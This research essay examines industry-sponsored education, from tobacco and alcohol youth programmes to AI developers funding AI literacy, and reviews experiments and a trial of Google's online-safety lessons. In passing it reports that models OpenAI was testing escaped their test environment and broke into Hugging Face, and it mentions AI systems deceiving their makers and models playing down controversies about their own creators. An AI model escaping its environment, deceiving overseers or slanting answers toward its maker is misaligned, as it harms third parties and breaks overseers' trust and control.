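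Some companies have sponsored slanted lessons. The e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs offered school districts $10,000 to use a prevention curriculum that did not mention JUUL or the industry's role in teenage tobacco use, according to CDC's *Tobacco Industry Sponsored Youth Prevention Programs in Schools*. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues describe an American programme, sponsored by BP and Shell, that told children "a little warming might be a good thing".

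### Making it the user's problem

The main account of individual-responsibility framing is *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), by the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein. It distinguishes measures that try to improve individuals' choices, such as calorie labels, from measures that change the system in which people choose, such as a sugar tax. Their reply to critics, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), uses the metaphor of a game, in which a sugar tax changes the rules and a calorie label helps the players to play better.

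They describe a recurring pattern. Companies that profit from the existing rules present a problem as one of personal weakness. Behavioural scientists, who study individuals, take up the idea and look for ways to help people choose better. Governments hope these methods will spare them an unpopular tax or regulation. The results disappoint, while the companies keep lobbying over the rules.

In the early 2000s, for example, the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", and in 2004 nearly 300,000 people filled in its online calculator. Campaigners, news organisations and government agencies then made their own calculators without BP having to pay them.

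But people also frame problems this way when no company has prompted them. Chater and Loewenstein did so themselves for about two decades. Psychologists have long found that people overestimate the role of character in behaviour and underestimate the role of circumstances. Researchers can also test a reworded letter on thousands of individuals more easily than a new tax on half a country. BP's campaign may therefore have succeeded because it suited how people already thought.

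Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, dismissed the claim about companies as a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein replied that companies don't need a secret agreement, because each can pursue public relations and lobbying on its own.

Other critics argued that society needs both kinds of measure, and Chater and Loewenstein agree. Advice to individuals can be sound, but they argue that its effects are usually small. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that try to change behaviour without bans or taxes. The average effect was 1.4%, against 8.7% in trials published in academic journals.

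### Slogans that nobody can object to

A slogan usually has to satisfy several groups. The company doesn't want to lose sales, its public partners want a health message, and customers don't want a lecture. A precise instruction, such as a maximum number of drinks, will annoy at least one group, while "Drink responsibly" lets everyone imagine the limit they prefer. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues count "responsible drinking" among the ambiguous terms that the alcohol industry favours. Australian shoppers gave widely varying explanations of the industry's slogan "Drinking: Do it properly".

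Those varied answers show that the slogan was vague, but not that the sponsor wanted it to be. Public bodies write vague slogans too, and any phrase short enough for a poster leaves something out. A record of the company turning down a clearer version would prove the funder's influence. The studies of alcohol and gambling slogans relied on published materials and members of the public, so they included no rejected drafts.

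### Goodwill

The classroom experiment in California suggested that prevention advertising can improve a company's image without changing teenagers' plans to smoke. Officials may also become more willing to listen to a company they think well of. In 1999 Philip Morris launched PM21, a programme that included advertisements about its gifts to the arts and to charities for homelessness and domestic abuse. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes confidential papers that describe an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris".

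Most corporate giving earns some goodwill, sometimes deservedly, but Philip Morris did not always seek credit for its gifts. In August 2000 it ordered a full-page advertisement for Life Skills Training in a magazine for school administrators, at a cost of $6,302.75. The course's publisher had accepted the gift on condition that the advertisement not name the company. An advertisement that didn't mention Philip Morris could not improve its reputation, so the company must also have valued the spread of the course itself.

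*Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries* (Witchalls, Pitt and colleagues, 2026) defines youth washing as companies' efforts to associate themselves with young people in ways that may improve their image and divert attention from harmful practices. The researchers searched company websites, social media, strategic plans and academic literature for examples from the alcohol, gambling, tobacco, fossil fuel and processed food industries, and found them in education, job training, sport, events and charity. Woodside Energy, an Australian gas producer, supports earth science lessons that link the state's success to its natural resources. Texaco sponsors a children's art competition in Ireland. The researchers also cite findings that young people believe such projects can offset the harm a company does.

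Witchalls and colleagues call their search exploratory. They looked for examples of youth washing, so they can't say how common it is. Their definition depends on what an activity "may" do for a company, and it covers both a youth orchestra's concert and a misleading lesson. They name large technology companies as another possible case but do not examine any.

### Heading off laws

In its internal papers, the tobacco industry was most explicit about its political aims. In 1991, Philip Morris planned to judge its "youth initiatives" by whether they led to fewer laws restricting its sales and marketing and more laws favouring the industry. The Tobacco Institute hoped that presenting smoking as an "adult" choice "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". A Philip Morris director cited growing pressure from "anti-tobacco forces" in Latin America in a 1994 plan for a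 youth campaign there, quoted in Essential Action's *Tobacco Industry "Youth Smoking Prevention" Programs* (2002).

Tobacco companies used voluntary restrictions in the same way. In 1973 a British American Tobacco official described an offer to withdraw tobacco advertisements in Hong Kong during children's viewing hours as "a phony way of showing sincerity", according to Tobacco in Australia's *Industry efforts to discourage smoking*. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that British tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective but promoted them to avoid binding rules.

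Sometimes the companies aimed their campaigns at legislators. The industry said one campaign would help parents keep their children from smoking, but introduced it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people. *Harmful Marketing* argues that the campaign's real purpose was to reassure political leaders that they didn't need to regulate. The proposed budget for the Life Skills Training project suggests similar priorities, with $5.8 million to influence decision-makers and about $3.3 million to train teachers.

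Philip Morris also hoped to influence how states spent their tobacco settlement money, an estimated $200 billion over 25 years. In July 1999 it wanted legislatures to put a significant part of the money into youth smoking prevention, including programmes like Life Skills Training. Two years later it offered grants of up to $1 million to states that would match them, with the stated purpose of getting Life Skills Training its own line in state budgets. Money spent on the course could not pay for advertisements like truth's. Mandel and colleagues could not determine how much settlement money, if any, the strategy redirected.

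Much of this evidence has the same weakness. The papers record what executives wanted, and staff who ran prevention programmes had a reason to exaggerate the programmes' political value to their bosses. Bills also fail for many reasons.

#### Do mild measures weaken support for strong ones?

A mild measure may reduce public support for a strong one, even when nobody plans it. As direct evidence, Chater and Loewenstein cite six experiments that Loewenstein and two other researchers published in 2019. In the first, 201 people considered a carbon tax, a charge on greenhouse gas emissions. Some could choose only the tax or nothing, and 70% chose the tax. Others could also choose a nudge that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Only 55% of this group supported the tax, although they could choose both measures.

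A later experiment tested whether people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. This time the researchers stressed what the carbon tax would cost households. Support for the tax was 45% on its own, 26% when they added the green energy nudge, and about 44% when they instead added a nudge about retirement saving. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. The tax was supported by 76% of those asked about it first and 59% of those asked about the green energy nudge first.

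The last experiment is the most useful for campaign designers. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When people considered the nudge first but also learned how little it would achieve, support for the tax was 72%, and their support for the nudge didn't fall.

Other researchers did not find displacement. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) tested 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia, followed by about 620 other Australian adults. Participants judged how effective different mixes of climate measures were. In the second experiment, some saw only individual actions and others only government policies. Afterwards, people supported government action about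 equally whatever they had seen.

The difference may come partly from the method. Participants in the 2019 experiments decided whether to adopt each measure, while Ghasemi and colleagues asked for ratings. But Ghasemi and colleagues were following up *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, which also showed people sets of individual or systemic measures and did find displacement. People who saw the individual measures proposed more solutions of that kind and held individuals more responsible. Chater and Loewenstein now accept that displacement doesn't always happen and that individual action sometimes increases support for stronger policies.

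None of these experiments used a company-funded lesson. If their results carry over to one, a campaign could limit the damage by admitting how little individual care can achieve. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a strong reason to omit that admission, and one that only wants a cheerful campaign may omit it too.

### Telling teenagers that a product is for adults

A cigarette company can hardly tell the public that nobody should smoke, because adults are its customers, but it can say that smoking is for adults. In American lawsuits between 1992 and 2002, company witnesses described prevention programmes as a way to delay the decision about smoking until people turned 18 and could choose for themselves.

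Presenting smoking as an adult choice may backfire because teenagers often want to seem older than they are. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* describes this as a "forbidden fruit" motivation. Teenagers who come to see smoking as a responsible choice for adults may start to plan on smoking later, and may then ask why they should have to wait. The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. It fits the link between the "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign and intentions to smoke soon, and the poor results of the companies' advertisements for parents, but neither finding shows that the adult theme was the cause.

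An independent campaign would face some of the same difficulty, since any honest lesson will mention the legal minimum age for buying cigarettes. But a health department can tell teenagers that adults should stop smoking too.

### What grantees leave out

Self-censorship by a charity or school that takes company money is the hardest form of funder influence to document, because people seldom write down what they have decided not to mention.

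The Life Skills Training papers show recipients being discreet about the money. In May 1999 Henry Marockie, West Virginia's superintendent of schools, told faculty leaders that "special funds" were available for prevention, without naming the two tobacco companies that had supplied them. The companies were named at a press conference the next month. According to Interactive, administrators elsewhere kept the course off public agendas to avoid provoking opposition. In 2005 the course's website denied ever accepting tobacco company money. Mandel and colleagues call this true but misleading, since Philip Morris had paid for the advertisement and the school grants.

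But keeping quiet about a funder is different from softening a lesson to benefit the funder. Botvin wanted to stay independent of the companies, and Mandel and colleagues do not report that he changed the course to please them.

Interactive, the evaluator, is more likely to have censored itself. It revised its research plan to be "more responsive to the needs" of the two companies, then left out the control group, saying those pupils were too different. Yet an appendix to its report gave similar smoking rates for the two groups, 7% and 6%. But Interactive did report that smoking had risen and that pupils' decision-making had got worse, findings that an evaluator trying only to please its clients would have left out.

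Outsiders can also mistake a funder's choice of grantees for self-censorship by the grantees. APCO did not invite proposals from schools that raised concerns about tobacco money when it first contacted them. The remaining schools were probably the least likely to complain, so they may have had no criticism to hold back.

### Which mechanisms need bad intent

A company that starts a programme to defeat a law does so deliberately, but the other mechanisms can operate without any such plan. The members of the tobacco task force may have sincerely believed that advertising didn't make children smoke, and they would have chosen the same course if they had been lying. Well-meaning people can produce an empty slogan. A company can gain goodwill without seeking it, and a grantee can become cautious without being asked to. Even displacement may happen without a plan, if hearing about a mild measure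 is enough to lower support for a strong one.

Chater and Loewenstein similarly blame corporate lobbying on the system rather than on executives' greed. The system, they argue, virtually requires executives to promote their company's interests whatever they personally believe. Even a decent executive can therefore approve a one-sided campaign.

Tobacco companies certainly used prevention for political ends, but it is much less certain how far a sincere company would distort a campaign. The best documents concern deliberate political use, which is least likely to apply to a sincere funder. For the ways a sincere funder's interest could still change a campaign, researchers mostly have finished materials to interpret and a few experiments with mixed results. Philip Morris's choice of Life Skills Training is better documented, but the company had political motives there too.

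### One brief, six reviews

An invented example shows how the distortion could happen without bad intent. Suppose a company that sells a chatbot wants to warn teenagers about its risks. Its education team writes a brief with five points:

1. Our chatbot gets about one health question in ten wrong.
2. We earn more when you spend longer talking to it.
3. For some homework, you will learn more without it.
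4. If it harms you, this is how to complain to us and to the regulator.
5. Lawmakers are still deciding the rules, and this is how to tell them what you think.

The brief then goes round for approval.

| Reviewer | Objection | What happens to the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Someone suing the company could quote the error rate in court | Point 1 becomes "Chatbots can make mistakes" |
| Product team | It designs the chatbot to be useful, and finds point 2 unfair | Point 2 becomes "Remember to take breaks" |
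| Marketing | The company sells a homework tool to schools, and point 3 would confuse teachers | Point 3 becomes "Use AI to help you think" |
| Government relations | The company would seem to be using children as lobbyists | Point 5 goes |
| Test audience | Teenagers find the complaints procedure dull | Point 4 becomes a link on the website |
| Partner charity | It notices what has gone, but its grant is up for renewal and a mild campaign seems better than none | No change |

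The finished poster reads "Check it, take breaks, keep thinking". The advice is sound, and every reviewer had a respectable reason for the changes they wanted. But teenagers who see it won't learn how often the chatbot is wrong, when they would be better off not using it, or how the company makes its money. The lawyers' caution has a precedent in the tobacco task force. Lorillard's lawyer and a manager at R.J. Reynolds thought it was too early to fund Life Skills Training, partly because of uncertainty about litigation, and neither company joined the project.

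An independent charity might have cut some of the same points from the brief. Its lawyers would have wanted evidence for the error rate, and its test audience would have found the complaints procedure just as dull. But it would have had no homework tool to sell and no product team to offend, so it would probably have kept the points about the company's income and about doing some homework without the chatbot.

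## Are AI developers in the same position as tobacco companies?

The chatbot company in that example weakened its warnings for reasons any seller might have. The World Health Organization's case for refusing tobacco industry money depends on a deeper conflict that goodwill cannot resolve. AI developers resemble cigarette makers in some ways and differ sharply in others, so the two need to be compared one feature at a time.

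### Warnings instead of denial

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. According to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and the industry kept asking for more evidence after that.

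Some AI developers have done nearly the reverse of what tobacco companies did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 27 August 2026 the two companies, with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The month before, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), some developers have also asked governments to regulate them, so that the technology does not advance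 faster than their ability to control it.

AI developers that have publicly acknowledged risks can fund a wider range of educational messages than Philip Morris could. A developer whose chief executive has already warned of mass unemployment or AI-designed weapons can describe those dangers in a leaflet without contradicting anything the company has said.

However, the warnings are mostly about AI being misused or getting out of control. Technology companies are less forthcoming about harm to their own customers. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. Cigarette companies settled on the same argument in 1953. The trial was about social media rather than chatbots, but Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, both develop AI.

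### A product worth using, and evidence only the maker has

Tobacco education aims to stop everyone from smoking, but few people want AI education to end all use of AI. A developer and a school can therefore both aim for sensible use.

But that shared goal does not remove the conflict. Alcohol companies also say they want customers to drink moderately, yet the school lessons they paid for left out or played down the risk of common cancers. The conflict arises when the best advice is to use the product less, so developers' position depends partly on what they sell. That advice may rarely be needed for a translation tool, but it is often needed when students use AI for homework, and it may be the main thing a lonely teenager with a chatbot companion needs to hear.

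AI developers know their models better than any outsider, just as cigarette makers knew more about cigarettes than the public did. That knowledge helps people only if the company shares it, and AI developers do publish some of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded their published plans for monitoring severe dangers. Most developers track two to four kinds: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Few explain why they leave others out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% on this measure.

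These documents are meant to cover extreme risks, so it is understandable that they contain little about homework. But they are the evidence that developers have volunteered most systematically, and they would be more useful to a teacher explaining bioweapons than to a parent deciding whether a chatbot suits a 12-year-old.

### People who know less about AI want it more

AI developers earn more when people use AI more, so they have a reason to fear good education only if understanding AI makes people want to use it less. Most people expect the opposite. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed 301 people online for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and 64% thought that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also asked senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products,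 and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

Seven studies pointed the other way. In six of them, people took a 17- or 25-question multiple-choice test about AI and reported how much they used AI or would like to. The last column of the table shows the difference in reported or desired use associated with one more correct answer.

| Who took part | What the researchers measured | Change per extra correct answer |
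|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Average agreement with four favourable statements about AI products and companies | No test; doubling a country's AI talent score went with about 6 percentage points less agreement |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.05 on a five-point scale |
| 401 people online | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.09 on a five-point scale |
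| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people online | Interest in AI products | −0.04 |
| 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks | −0.05 |
| 1,006 people online | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks | −0.12 if the task seemed to need human qualities; +0.08 if it did not |

In the student study, a score of 1 meant refusing to use the chatbot at all and 5 meant handing in its text unchanged. On average, a student who got ten more questions right than a classmate would score half a point lower.

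Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. A person who doesn't know how a chatbot writes a love poem may be awed that it can, and awe makes people want to use it. Someone who knows that the program learned patterns from many poems is less impressed. The theory fits the last study, where the link reversed for tasks that people don't consider especially human. It also fits the fifth, where people who scored higher thought AI was more capable and feared it less, but still wanted to use it less.

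The article advises marketers that companies "may benefit" from targeting customers who know less about AI, and that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal. The abstract that Longoni deposited at Bocconi University goes further, stating that keeping "an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". The journal's publisher, the American Marketing Association, evidently saw the problem. Its *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks readers where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading people.

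A sponsor could follow the advice without teaching anything false, by funding lessons on writing good prompts and skipping the ones on how the system produces its answers. People would learn to use AI competently but would still see it as magical.

This evidence is limited. Nobody in these studies received any teaching, so they cannot show that a course would make people want AI less. Keen users may differ from reluctant ones in ways the researchers did not measure, although in one study the link remained after adjustment for general knowledge, enthusiasm for technology and desire for independence. About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the result. The country survey dates from 2021, and the students saw writing from an early version of ChatGPT. People may feel less awe now that chatbots are ordinary.

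The incentive also varies among developers. One that sells data tools to businesses might gain from customers who understand AI, since people who know more about AI are keener to use it for tasks that seem mechanical. One that sells companionship has more to lose. The insurance executives wanted knowledgeable customers, which suggests that sellers had not noticed the incentive before the article appeared. The study shows that developers may have a motive to keep education shallow, but not that any of them have acted on it.

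### What the teaching materials contain

A better test would compare lessons that developers wrote with lessons that the industry had no part in. No such comparison exists for AI, but three sets of material show what people are being told.

#### The companies' own safety documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, collected 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by searching for words such as harm, trust and accountability. They then read the documents closely to see how the companies divided authority and blame.

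The AI companies openly discussed biased answers, misinformation, flattery, AI-designed bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. Google illustrated the problem of badly chosen goals with a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet. By contrast, Landman and colleagues found no mention of nicotine addiction in the tobacco companies' youth programmes.

The companies described safety as a duty they shared with users, governments and civil society, but De and colleagues found it unclear who would answer for an actual injury. Google advised governments to be cautious about making anyone newly liable for AI systems. It also warned that users may trust an AI system more than they should, which is sound advice but leaves part of the work of staying safe to the user. Anthropic asked for regulation "as surgical as possible".

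De and colleagues were looking for signs of corporate power, and another team might have read the same sentences more kindly. They had no comparison group, such as safety pages from universities or charities. Most of the documents were blog posts and policy statements from before August 2025 rather than lessons. These documents show what a developer is comfortable publishing under its own name, so a lesson written by a developer would probably be franker about hazards than about liability. De and colleagues also caution that companies increasingly promote AI literacy on their own terms, putting products directly into classrooms.

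#### The Labor Department's course

In March 2026 the US Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free course of seven daily lessons, each under ten minutes, sent by text message. Department staff developed the content, so no AI developer appears to have written it. Arist, which specialises in text-message courses, delivered it without charge and without a contracting process, according to Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026).

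Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, thought it "a nice little course in general". It taught people to give a chatbot context, be specific and check its answers. He also found it too optimistic in places. It repeatedly promised that AI would free up time, though there is little early evidence that it does, and it linked to a video suggesting that people could ask a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat.

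One lesson listed more than a dozen tools to explore, including chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. At the end, the course asked how often people now used AI. It applauded those who answered "a few times a week" and challenged those who answered "occasionally" to hand one routine task to AI that week. Arist's chief executive presented increased use as a success, telling a conference that early data showed the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage".

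Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, said it was "misleading at best" to tell trainees that the big danger in using AI is failing to check facts, when workers worry about being replaced or about employers demanding impossible speeds. The training frames the risk as a matter of individual responsibility, and it came from a government department. The administration's friendliness to the AI industry may explain some of this framing. But, as with the alcohol lessons, the framing alone is weak evidence of a sponsor's influence.

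#### What states tell their schools

Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, read the advice that the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico give to schools, 1,539 pages in all. They recorded whether each of the 36 documents addressed a topic:

| Topic | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 97% |
| Cheating and academic integrity | 97% |
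| Biased algorithms | 97% |
| Preparing pupils for work | 86% |
| Personalised learning | 86% |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 50% |
| AI companion apps | 22% |

State guidance often presents AI as urgent for pupils' careers. Maine's says educators "must embrace AI in the classroom". Deepfakes and companion apps get the least attention. Both are newer subjects, and companion apps are where a developer's interest and a child's are most likely to clash. Memon and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for part of this pattern. States can already cite laws on privacy and disability, and most of the documents that mention deepfakes or companion apps were issued or updated in 2026.

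States borrowed heavily in writing their school guidance. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that the computing charity Code.org helped to launch, and Wyoming used its template word for word. Five states credited students as contributors, and none credited parents. Memon and colleagues traced citations and named contributors, not money, so their work can't show whether developers influenced the guidance. Their findings do show that one organisation's wording can spread through much of the country without a mandate, so a developer that wanted to influence school guidance would need to persuade very few people.

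*AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power*, an essay published by the Modern Language Association, applies the term "literacy sponsor" to companies such as Google that have signed the White House's pledge to support AI education. Sponsors teach a skill and gain something from teaching it. The publisher of a child's first reading book is also a sponsor by that definition, so calling a company a sponsor shows that it has an interest in the teaching but doesn't show that its lessons are bad.

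Many pupils will learn about AI by asking a chatbot, so AI developers' products could bias what pupils learn in a way that tobacco companies' products could not. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably different companies' models describe news stories about AI companies, and found that some play down controversies involving their own creators. Even if a school chose an impartial textbook on AI, its pupils could still get biased answers from a chatbot.

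### Does talk of catastrophe serve the developers?

Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that AI companies do not deny danger, and thinks this makes them cleverer than the tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril's argument starts in early 2023, when European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Executives began to warn that AI could end civilisation, which made present harms look small and implied that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated their warning in a speech, then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Months later she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

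The events did happen in that order, but this doesn't show that one caused the next, and Kayser-Bril has no evidence like the tobacco industry's internal papers. The essay suggests that the executives "perhaps" agreed on the strategy in secret, but more likely just saw that the story worked. It also calls the dangers speculative, which was easier to say of hacking in 2023 than after August 2026, when the companies' warning followed a real break-in by a developer's own models.

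#### Whether warnings distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first half of the charge, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each person saw either no headlines or five news headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

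The catastrophe headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce worry about AI's ability to cause present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and in the first experiment that worry rose by 0.18 points. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

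In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The third, larger experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, well within what chance would produce. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

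However, participants in the experiments saw only five headlines in one sitting, and the sample did not include the people who set agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes these limits and says the experiments leave open what happens to regulators' attention and research funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that examines each premise of the distraction argument, comes closest to an answer. It finds that attention to present problems has not fallen as talk of catastrophe has grown, and has sometimes risen. That is a judgement about trends, and nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of catastrophe.

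#### Whether warnings are cheap

Critics could also complain that warnings of extinction do developers little harm because they move so few people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation. They found that concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, which gives them a reason to find out which messages are effective but may also make them readier to accept these results.

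If they are right, a developer can sincerely warn about the end of the world and face less public pressure than if it were equally frank about its effect on teenagers. This can happen even if nobody planned it.

Developers' own words give some support to the second half of Kayser-Bril's charge, that warnings make them seem indispensable. In one of the documents that De and colleagues read, OpenAI reasons that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of human-level AI on society, which makes the danger a reason for the company to build. No experiment has tested whether the public draws the same conclusion from a developer's warning, though one easily could.

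### Warning in public, lobbying in private

When the August 2026 letter appeared, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, accused its signatories of hypocrisy. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch said the companies were warning of danger "while spending millions for their lobbyists" to weaken or block binding rules. The letter asked for more government investment and cooperation, and Branch argued that a threat serious enough to justify those also justified independent oversight of the companies.

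The charge covers the whole industry but fits some companies better than others. Branch (2025) had told a congressional committee the previous December that lawmakers were under pressure to override state AI laws and grant AI developers broad immunity. Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Public Citizen itself, in another document, counts AI labs among those who have called for better regulation for years.

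Branch's argument is stronger on voluntary promises. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* rejects the idea that such alliances can replace government rules. British tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements that they knew were ineffective. Nobody has shown that the AI alliance's members expect it to fail, but an outsider in the 1980s would not have known that the tobacco companies considered their agreements ineffective either.

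*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to map how companies pursue regulatory capture. It lists 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials, hyping technology and playing down harms. Paying for research and education is also on the list, so a developer-funded course would count whatever it taught. The paper's examples of public campaigns include Meta's multimillion-dollar advertising that presents data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

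That total does not measure how much capture occurs, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that the researchers had put together because it dealt with capture. The rest came from Reuters, around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on which articles were included. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking or misreading existing law, which may be worse than capture but is a different thing.

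They did record the arguments that companies and officials used against regulation, which bears directly on Kayser-Bril's theory. The most common were that rules stifle innovation (16 articles) and that they are red tape (15), followed by appeals to national interest and competitiveness. Most regulated industries use these arguments. Catastrophe is not among the 11 arguments they identified, even though the sample covers the months around the 2023 British summit, when extinction was on the agenda in Downing Street and the White House. Some warnings of catastrophe may have been counted under another heading, such as the case for self-regulation. Still, if such warnings were the industry's main argument against regulation, they should have appeared in the list.

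The articles stop in March 2025, so they don't cover the year in which one large developer paid to campaign for regulation while people from another paid to campaign against it.

### Where the comparison holds

For user-level risk, AI developers are closer to alcohol companies than to tobacco companies. Their product has a sensible use, so they can honestly teach most of what a good course contains, including how to check an answer and what not to type into a chatbot. But they have a reason to leave out the parts that would lower demand, such as when not to use the tool, how the company earns its money and why the system is less magical than it looks. Being frank about extreme risks does little to change this, because a developer that supports strict rules on biological weapons earns money from pupils' use of its chatbot just as a developer that opposes them does. A developer closely resembles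 a tobacco company if it lobbies against legal protections for the users it proposes to teach, because it can use the lessons to argue that those protections are unnecessary.

With society-level risk, a developer's attitude to regulation matters much more. A developer that wants binding rules has no need to hide the danger and may describe it better than anyone. But it has an interest in which rules are adopted, and will tend to favour ones it can live with, perhaps more easily than smaller rivals can. A campaign it funds may present "surgical" regulation as the natural response to a threat that others think justifies slowing or stopping AI development. The public would then be well informed about the problem but hear about only a narrow range of solutions.

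A developer that fights regulation is in much the same position as Philip Morris in 1991, when the company planned to judge its youth programmes by whether they led to fewer restrictive laws. Teaching people about AI's risks to society also means teaching them about whether to have such laws. WHO's advice to refuse such funding fits this case well, even though AI, unlike tobacco, is useful to most of the people who use it.

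Individual AI companies have taken mixed positions on risk and regulation. OpenAI signed the 2026 warning, yet its president helps fund the campaign for lighter regulation, and in California the company has both fought and backed rules on children and chatbots. Google discussed the risk of AI systems deceiving their makers and, in the same body of documents, urged governments to go slowly on liability. A school or charity considering a developer's offer would learn more from the company's lobbying on the subject of the proposed lessons than from its general statements about the dangers of AI.

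## Does teaching people about AI and online risks work?

The dispute over who should pay for AI education matters less if it has little effect, as was the case with the American government's anti-drug campaign. The effect of lessons and warnings is easier to test for AI than it was for tobacco, because researchers can randomly assign people to receive them and then observe how they use a chatbot. Google has also supported trials of two of its own programmes.

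### Google's internet safety lessons

Be Internet Awesome, Google's free lessons on online safety, has had a stricter test than most school programmes about technology. According to Google's *Helping kids be safe, confident online explorers*, the company commissioned the evaluation from the Crimes Against Children Research Center at the University of New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned American elementary schools either to teach the five lessons during the 2018–19 school year or to wait until after the final survey. Because they assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils (a cluster-randomised trial), pupils in the comparison group were unlikely to pick up the lessons from friends.

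The analysis covered 1,072 pupils in grades 4 to 6, mostly aged 9 to 12, at 14 schools. They answered the second survey 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons ended. The table compares pupils who had taken the lessons with those who had not.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowing what "catfishing" means | Odds ratio 1.99 |
| Knowing what a "digital footprint" is | Odds ratio 2.09 |
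| Recognising signs of a safe website | Odds ratio 2.07 |
| Knowing what "hacker" and "trolling" mean | No significant difference |
| Feeling able to deal with someone being mean online | Odds ratio 1.34 |
| Feeling able to deal with something upsetting online | Odds ratio 1.54 |
| Privacy habits and attitudes | No significant difference |
| Asking a parent for help with an online problem | No significant difference |
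| Harassing others online | Odds ratio 1.96, not significant |
| Civility online, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 0.72 points higher, not significant |

Pupils learned some terms and felt more confident, but the researchers did not detect any improvement in how the pupils behaved. The odds ratio for harassment was 1.96, which suggests an increase, but this could be due to chance.

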